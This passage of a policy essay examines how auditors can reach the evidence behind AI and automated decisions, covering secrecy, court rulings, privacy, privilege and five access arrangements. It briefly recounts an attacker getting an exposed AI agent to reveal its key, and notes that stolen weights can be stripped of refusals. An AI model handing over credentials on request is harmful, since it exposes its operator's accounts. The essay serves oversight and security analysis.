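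An auditor isn't a competitor, and a company doesn't normally lose a trade secret by showing it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories.

The secrecy objection also covers less than it first seems to. The benefits chatbot's income limit is public policy, so nobody can plausibly call it a secret. The vendor's method for training its filter may be very valuable to a rival, but the tenant's auditor mainly needs to know what the filter did to one sentence.

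Auditors who examine several competing companies still pose a risk. They can't forget one company's methods before they visit the next, and they might accidentally pass on an idea.

### How courts have treated secret software

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after a drive-by shooting. Among the reasons for refusing probation, the judge cited his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

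In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis because he had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers about matters such as past arrests. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score also had to carry a warning to the judge that the weighting was secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias.

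The court's reasoning is weak on the main point, because checking the inputs doesn't show what the program does with them. The tenant could confirm that the chatbot had her income as $2,200 and still not know which limit it applied. Because of the secrecy, the two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the program only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court approved the use of gender without establishing which account was true. A judge who reads the warning label still can't tell how careful to be without knowing the weights.

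A New Jersey court reached the opposite decision five years later. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and some of the DNA samples were too small or mixed for traditional analysis. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele connected Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the program's source code to challenge its reliability before trial, but the trial judge refused.

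In the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeal judges reversed that decision and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which is a court order that restricts who may see material and what they may do with it. They held that intellectual property law "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" in a hearing of this kind. A defendant has to show a particular need, and the judge considers:

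1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's secrets
4. anything else relevant about the case

Cybergenetics had argued that 36 validation studies made it unnecessary to review the code. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of those. According to Upturn, a group that advised the court, the software version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the company cited. Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those rulings, because none of the courts had considered whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Many had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which relied on two studies that Perlin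 had helped write.

The judges' best evidence came from a different DNA program, used by New York City's medical examiner. It had passed several validation studies, but after a federal judge unsealed its code, reviewers found that it was dropping some of the DNA data from its calculation without notifying the user. Their other example, STRmix, is less convincing. The judges acknowledged that testing, not code reading, first exposed its errors, and STRmix (2021) responded that some of what the outside groups had told the court about its software was wrong.

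The order in Pickett's case covered bug reports and change logs as well as code, and the tenant's auditor would want the same records for the vendor's filter. But the order applies to a criminal defendant challenging new DNA software in New Jersey. The stage of the case also helps explain why Loomis lost, because the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. In Pickett's case, the state still had to prove that the software was reliable enough to use in court.

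The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, chose a third solution, in which an authority or a judge examines the secret. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit as too poor. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, but an Austrian law generally excluded such requests if the answer would endanger a trade secret.

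The court ruled that a country can't deny access in advance through a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The company can't just give her a formula, because few people could understand it, but it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

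If the tenant lived in the EU, she could ask whether she would have qualified without her partner's wages. A counterfactual replay answers the same question, but here the company would run it and report the answer. The right applies only to fully automated decisions, so the city might avoid it by having a caseworker properly consider each refusal before approving it. It also entitles her to an explanation, not to the files. Mondaq's commentary on the ruling predicts disputes about when and how companies should hand over their secrets, and more work for the authorities. An authority without engineers could struggle to judge whether a filter's code is really a secret or whether the company has explained it honestly.

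### Contracts and licences

The deployer may want to help the tenant's auditor, but its contract with the vendor may forbid it to disclose technical documents. If it disclosed them anyway, the vendor could sue or cut off the model on which the service depends. Licences often prohibit reverse engineering too. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, lists claims for breach of contract or copyright among the main risks for outside researchers. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling may have narrowed the federal computer-hacking law, but NTIA found that researchers still feared the law.

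A private contract can't override a court order or a regulator's legal powers, and confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for both. EU law voids contract terms that stop a lawful user of a program from observing or testing how it works. That rule helps with software the deployer has a copy of, but much less with a model on the vendor's servers.

Without a legal order, the contract's limits on access mostly hold. The city can best avoid this problem before it signs, by requiring the deployer and the vendor to let a specified kind of auditor test the service and see the filter records after a complaint. For independent researchers, Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect them from legal liability if they work in good faith and follow accepted practices.

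### Users' privacy

The tenant's log entry records that her partner threatened her, and he might read it if it leaked. The auditor also needs other tenants' records to count the people the fault affected, and those tenants have not agreed to share them. This privacy objection deserves the most sympathy of all the objections, because the people at risk have no part in the dispute.

The tenant can consent to the release of her own record, which is enough to investigate her case. For other people's records, the auditor can often work with a sample, with copies that have names and addresses removed, or with totals alone. The court in the ChatGPT case used a sample, had identifying details removed, and limited who could read the chats. NTIA adds that researchers can collect less data and submit their plans to an ethics board.

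These measures don't remove the conflict entirely. To check whether a chatbot treats victims of violence unfairly, somebody has to identify messages about violence, which are the ones people would least like a stranger to read.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. US law also gives some protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit. These protections are justified because an engineer who has just found a fault should be able to tell the company's lawyer about it frankly. If the company feared that every memo to its lawyers would reach an opponent, it might stop asking for advice or stop writing things down.

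Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The vendor can withhold its lawyer's email assessing the tenant's claim, but it can't withhold the filter's log just because someone attached it to that email. Software writes logs automatically, and engineers write bug tickets to get bugs fixed, so neither is normally legal advice.

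Incident reports are harder to classify, because companies often have their lawyers commission them. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged it. The firm already had a contract for such work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit.

Companies have a better argument for refusing access when an audit is voluntary, because showing a privileged memo to an outsider may lose them the right to withhold it from everyone else. The risk is smaller for documents prepared for a lawsuit. In 2010 an appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not given up its right to withhold such documents by sharing them with its financial auditor, Deloitte. It's less clear that a company could safely share them with an AI auditor that intends to publish its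 findings.

The auditor can usually do without the opinions of the company's lawyers. It should ask for the underlying records and for a list of everything the company has withheld, with the date, author and reason for each item. The auditor can then challenge doubtful claims, such as a claim that 40 bug tickets are privileged.

### The risk of a leak, and METR's own incidents

The security objection is strongest for model weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the vendor's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copy. A leaked filter threshold does less damage, but it would let an attacker adjust messages until they score just below it.

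The objection is weak for the benefits chatbot's eligibility rules, which are already public. It is stronger for a fraud-detection rule, because a fraudster could learn from it how to avoid being caught.

Even careful auditors can leak a company's secrets. METR (2026) described how it protects them. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions.

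The following month, an attacker stole one of its keys. METR (2026) reported in August that a researcher had set up AI agents on a personal server, behind a login page. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently turned the login off. The attacker found the server, probably by scanning lists of newly registered websites, and asked an agent to reveal its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access.

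METR didn't notice because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce odd errors. Its dashboard also didn't show everyone the relevant requests, and the developer had given it free credits, so there was no bill that might have alerted staff.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a flaw in its public website that could have exposed a database of unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs stored there by mistake. The hackers tested that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it and reported it.

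METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only for public models because the researcher had no access to anything more secret. METR's policy of separating secrets therefore limited the damage, although its other precautions did not prevent the theft. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services away from its internal systems.

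These incidents justify much of the companies' caution. METR had a security certification and outside expert advisers, and a housing charity would have neither. An auditor that works with several leading companies is also an attractive target, since one break-in could expose all of them. But this is mainly a reason not to give auditors copies to take away, because a break-in at the auditor would expose only its notes if the evidence stayed on the company's machines.

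### Five ways to let an auditor in

Each of these arrangements protects the evidence in a different way, and each suits some kinds of evidence better than others.

| Arrangement | Evidence it suits | Main cost | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Rule bundles, source code, vendor documents | Experts' time and travel | Small if a court sets the terms; large if the company watches and keeps the notes |
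| Queries on the company's machines | Logs and replays | The company's engineers | The company sees every question and could alter the answers |
| Secure hardware | Replays and tests of filters | Special servers and custom software | Small during the test, but the company supplies the files |
| Evaluators inside the company | All five kinds | Months of skilled work on both sides | Large if the company chooses them and can send them away |
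| Cryptographic proofs | Compiled instruction sets and logs | Heavy computing and early preparation | Small, but the auditor learns only what the proof covers |

To set up a reading room, the two sides or a judge first decide which files the auditor may see and who may see them. The company then loads the files onto a computer with no internet connection, where the auditor's expert can read and search them, run the code if the terms allow it, and take out notes or short extracts. The company can check the draft report for secrets before publication.

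The details determine whether this is worth doing. In Pickett's case, Cybergenetics had offered a reading room, and the defence had proposed different terms:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten, and surrendered to the company | Notes and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Running the code | Not possible | Allowed, with the necessary software |
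| Supervision | A company representative and constant video | No special supervision |
| Breach | Automatic liability of $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal penalties |

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour, so reading all of it would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of work. He meant this as an argument against reviewing the code, but the judges took it as proof that reading it on a screen and taking notes by hand would be useless. The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept most of the other restrictions. The judges noted that a model order used in California's biggest patent cases sets no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

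Supervision also affects the auditor's independence, because a company that watches which files the expert opens learns what the expert suspects and has time to prepare an answer.

The auditor can write a query for the company to run on its own machines. The company first checks that the query won't expose anything private, and the auditor receives only the result. For example, the auditor might ask how many people with incomes between $2,000 and $2,400 the chatbot refused in March. NTIA recommends a software interface between the researcher and the system for this purpose.

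Totals can still reveal individuals. If the chatbot refused 412 people in the whole city and 411 outside the tenant's building, somebody in that building was refused. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. In a common version, the chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is

e^(−*εt*)

where *ε* sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. With *ε* = 0.5, the noise stays within 6 about 95% of the time, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The auditor would see a figure between 406 and 418, which is good enough to show that the problem is large. But the same noise would make a true count of 3 meaningless. The company also has to limit the number of queries, since an auditor who asked the same question a hundred times could average the noise away.

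The auditor has to trust that the company ran the query honestly on the full data. One way to check is to send the chatbot test messages in advance through ordinary accounts and see whether the totals include them.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditor a summary or analysis. The auditor should first test the system on files whose contents are already known, given how much METR's AI analysts missed at OpenAI.

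**Secure hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't normally look into. This lets an auditor test a vendor's filter without seeing the filter or showing the vendor the tests. The vendor and the auditor first agree on a test program. The server starts it and produces an attestation (a signed record of which program is running), which both sides check before they send anything. The vendor then sends its encrypted filter, the auditor sends encrypted test messages, and the program releases only the agreed result, such as the share of messages from which the filter deleted a sentence.

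This works well when the auditor knows exactly what to test, but not when it needs to explore. The vendor could also load a different filter from the one that ran on 9 March undetected, unless someone outside the company already holds the old filter's hash. The vendor may also have physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with such access could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure hardware, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Both sides might therefore prefer a server in a third party's data centre.

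A company can check evaluators' backgrounds and then let them work inside it with access similar to an employee's, as METR's team now has at Anthropic. This suits investigations in which nobody yet knows what to ask for, because an insider can overhear things that no query would return, such as the filter team having problems one week in March.

Supporters of this approach often cite the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has placed teams of examiners inside major banks. It is a mixed precedent. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. People who spend every day with a company's staff can start to see things as the company does, even if a public body pays their salaries.

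Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the pressure on auditors by making them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs in either direction. Neither measure deals with a company's right to redact, which limited what METR could publish in 2026.

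Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say outside their reports. Under METR's policy, staff should base comments about AI companies only on public information and avoid sweeping statements about what no company can yet do. A legislator who asks METR's staff for advice may therefore not hear everything the staff know. METR needs such a rule to keep companies' trust, but it leaves the public less informed.

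**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al.) proposes using such proofs for automated decisions. The deployer would first publish a commitment to its rules, which is a hash of the rule file together with a long random number. This reveals nothing about the rules but prevents the deployer from swapping them later. For each decision, the software would then produce a proof that the result follows from the committed rules and the recorded facts. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the rules or the facts.

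If the deployer had committed to the new rules on 1 March, the server that still ran February's rules could not have produced a valid proof for the tenant's refusal, and that failure would have exposed the fault at once. But if the deployer had committed to the wrong limit, every proof would have been valid and the tenant would still have been refused.

The method is practical for simple eligibility code but takes a lot of computation for language models. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later methods may be faster, but a vendor is unlikely to produce a proof for every chat.

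### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Under any of these arrangements, the auditor still needs to talk with the people who built the system. Staff can explain what a log field means or mention a record the auditor didn't know about, but they may hesitate if they could lose their jobs for doing so.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no details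 of what the researchers had done. OpenAI answered their public letter with an internal memo as well as a statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three say they acted within the company's working norms at the time. They fear that if normal conduct can become grounds for sudden dismissal,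 "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the policy or said what information the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. A company is entitled to punish a serious breach of confidentiality, and an employee can commit one while honestly trying to help an auditor.

The effect on audits is much the same whoever is right. An engineer who reads that OpenAI fired METR's main contact over his communications with METR will probably answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, and the evaluator may never find out what the engineer left out.

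California's SB 53 gives such staff limited protection. It forbids developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or the appropriate people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator.

An access agreement could fill some of the gap. It could state in writing which subjects staff may discuss and through which channels, name someone who can quickly approve anything doubtful, and bar the company from punishing staff for honest answers within those limits. The company would then have a clear rule to enforce, and an engineer with something awkward to tell the auditor could check whether it was allowed before speaking.
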